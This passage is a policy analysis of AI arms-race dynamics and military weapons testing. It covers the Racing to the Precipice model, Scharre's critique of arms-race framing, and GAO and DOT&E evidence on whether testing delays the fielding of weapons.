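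Fear of a rival can push both sides into taking more risk than either wants. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman presented a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so safety slows a team down. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a team wins safely, each other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

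With two teams, the result follows in a few lines. Say the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The other team can still win by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its expected gain is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It will therefore cut safety if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ ÷ e

The leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead divided by the level of enmity, Δ ÷ e (capped at 1). With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the highest possible safety level is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If e falls to 0.4, safety can rise to 0.5, and if e falls to 0.2, the leader can be perfectly safe.

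Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows the race is close has more to gain from reducing safety. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, and enmity is complete. If two teams know neither their own capability nor the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.3. If they know both, safety equals the gap between their capabilities, which averages only 0.2.

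The model fits most weapons poorly, because a country that fields a drone second can still win the war, and a faulty drone usually hurts its owner more than the rival. It is a better fit for systems whose mistakes could start a war, since both sides would then suffer.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) argues that there is no AI arms race, but that believing in one is dangerous. Political scientists generally reserve the term for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast. Under one definition Scharre uses, normal growth is 4% to 5% a year, and growth in an arms race is more than 10%. In 2020 the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, roughly 0.7% of its budget.

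The spending argument is out of date. Steckler puts American defence appropriations at about $1 trillion in 2026 and says the president has requested $1.5 trillion for 2027, a 50% increase if Congress agrees. Growth on that scale is no longer normal, although one country's request doesn't establish that there is an arms race, and most of the money isn't for AI.

Scharre's warning about testing doesn't depend on the definition. He separates the risk that combat becomes too fast for people to control from the risk that armed forces rush new systems into service. Believing that a rival is close is enough to create the second risk. In the race model, under complete enmity, a leader who is ahead by 0.5 but thinks the lead is 0.1 will choose a safety level of 0.1, when it could have chosen 0.5 and still won. Scharre therefore advises governments to avoid talk of an "AI arms race" and to show rivals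 that they take testing seriously.

His main example of a cut test, though, does not involve a rival. Developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, planned 103 tests of a condition in which a rotor loses lift as it sinks through its own downwash, but they ran only 33 because of schedule pressure. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline.

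Evidence about China's testing is thin. Scharre quotes a prediction by the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up, that Russia and China would probably test AI systems less rigorously than the United States. Sam Bresnick of CSET, who reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for a 2024 report, found Chinese defence scholars worrying about unreliable AI and inadequate testing. Their worry suggests that China has a problem with testing and that some of its experts want to fix it. Neither source shows how many trials a Chinese weapon must pass, and nobody outside China seems able to describe the standard an American official would be matching by cutting a test to keep up with China.

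### Does testing delay weapons?

Cutting tests saves time only if testing was causing delays. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) examines 454 programmes that DOT&E oversaw in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. Military officials named 42 that had serious disputes with DOT&E over testing. GAO looked closely at ten of the worst and found that DOT&E had valid concerns in all of them. Only three disputes had considerable effects on cost or schedule.

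One of the three concerned the next version of Aegis. DOT&E wanted to fire missiles, including supersonic ones, at a crewless ship carrying the new system, because such tests are too dangerous near a crewed ship. The Navy preferred to combine results from several easier tests. Using the crewless ship would have cost an extra $320 million to $470 million, though the Navy might have recovered about $230 million by reusing the equipment.

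GAO studied disputes, but a test that everyone agrees on still takes months, and officials also complained about how long DOT&E took to approve plans. The study therefore doesn't rule out significant delays from operational testing, although the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, treats it as proof that there are none (POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits*).

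DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) addresses the question more directly. It examines 115 programmes that ran at least six months late and finds that most were delayed for several reasons.

| Cause | Programmes affected, of 115 |
|---|---|
| Testing found a performance problem | 87 |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 |
| Manufacturing, software or integration | 61 |
| Trouble running the tests, such as missing targets or ships | 26 |

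DOT&E found that trouble running the tests was never the only cause of delay. It has an obvious interest in this result, and it counted causes without measuring how many months each one added. But it is right to distinguish delays caused by running tests from delays caused by fixing the defects they reveal. If a test shows that a missile misses, the defect is the reason for the months spent fixing it, and skipping the test would only leave the defect for troops to discover.

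A delay in approving full-rate production does not always delay fielding. By DOT&E's count, full-rate production of Patriot's PAC-3 missile was at least 15 years late, after a 2002 test showed that the system did not meet all its main requirements. The Army kept buying the missiles and used them in Iraq in 2003. Full-rate production of the MQ-9 Reaper drone slipped by more than seven years without affecting deliveries.

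Later figures suggest the same thing. In 2020 GAO reported that schedules had grown by about 13% in major programmes that tested a complete prototype before settling the design, and by 43% in those that did not. The difference may exist only because well-run programmes both test early and finish on time. In June 2025 GAO put the average expected time to deliver a major weapon's first usable version at about 12 years, up from 10 in 2019. When GAO drafted a report on testing that year, the Pentagon and the Navy objected that it unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO clarified that delays have several causes, including technical problems that programmes discover late.

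Testing can still be slow. The Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, a drone helicopter, in 2012 to meet an urgent need. It flew a year later, but according to Steckler the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, after six years of further development and assessment. Accidents then grounded it for months in 2020. Six years is hard to defend when the need is urgent, and the extra work did not remove all the faults.

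Nearly all this evidence comes from large, slow programmes. A six-month test adds about 4% to a 12-year programme, but it would equal more than half the time LUCAS took to go from contract to combat. Testing could therefore be the main delay for cheap drones and software, but the studies of large programmes don't show whether it is.

### Keeping both speed and evidence

A force can field a system sooner and still collect test evidence. The table uses the earlier example of a system with a 20% chance of a defect that would kill 100 people. We assume that a two-month test would find half of such defects. We also assume that limiting the system to its safest uses during a six-month test would save half as many lives as unrestricted use, and that a defect would kill 10 people in that time. These figures are illustrative too.

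| Plan | Deaths from waiting | Expected deaths from a defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field now | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Test for six months | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Test for two months | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Test for six months, with limited use meanwhile | 6 | 8 | 14 |

Both compromises are better than either fielding the weapon immediately or waiting for the full test. The two-month test does well because early trials tend to reveal the most common faults, so each further month reveals fewer. It would do badly if the likely defects were rare ones that take thousands of trials to find.

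Limited use works when a commander can separate safe cases from dangerous ones. For example, a navy could let a ship's automatic defence fire at sea-skimming missiles far from any airway before trusting it near an airport. Such limits are hard to keep once a war starts, as the Army showed when it abandoned its early ban on Patriot's automatic mode.

Bringing in testers early adds almost no time, because they work while engineers are still designing. It can even save time. Air Force testers told GAO that they depend on programme officials to obtain a contractor's data and computer models, and that in some cases this took an extra year of negotiation. The original contract could have required the contractor to provide the data.

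Repeated small tests suit software that changes often, if testers keep the results and rerun the old cases. They also give soldiers a say before a design is fixed. Steckler describes the Army's decade-long attempt to pair its Shadow drone with Apache helicopters. The drone took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather the Apaches could handle, and Steckler thinks candid reports from the crews might have ended the effort much sooner. He recommends anonymous channels for reporting systems that fail, and dedicated staff who attack autonomous systems as an enemy would.

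Monitoring after release is useful only if someone has the authority to withdraw the system, and it helps to agree in advance on what would trigger a withdrawal. Suppose the rule is to ground a weapon after its second wrong attack. A weapon that errs once in 100 attacks would stay in service for about 200 attacks on average, while one that errs once in 10,000 would stay for about 20,000. If people recognise only one wrong attack in 20, the less reliable weapon would stay in service for about 4,000 attacks and make about 40 mistakes. The rule also requires that commanders have an alternative, since a commander with no other defence against missiles will not ground a weapon that works most of the time.

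In December 2025 GAO compared the Pentagon's testing rules with the methods of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use detailed virtual copies of the product and keep asking users what they think. The rules for software and urgent needs included some of these methods, but those for major weapons and the middle tier, which account for most of the spending, largely did not. Officials in nearly half the programmes GAO reviewed said they had not asked testers for advice when planning how to buy the weapon. Navy testers said many programmes choose to put off testing while they deal with other problems.

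GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon and the services accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one, which would have required the Navy's test plans to include an agreement on how users would give feedback throughout testing. The Navy answered that its policy already called for working with fleet operators, but GAO did not consider that equivalent. In November 2025, while GAO was finishing its report, Hegseth ordered officials to modernise test facilities and adopt a more adaptable approach to testing, which fits GAO's advice. He also told them in the same memorandum to reduce oversight of tests.
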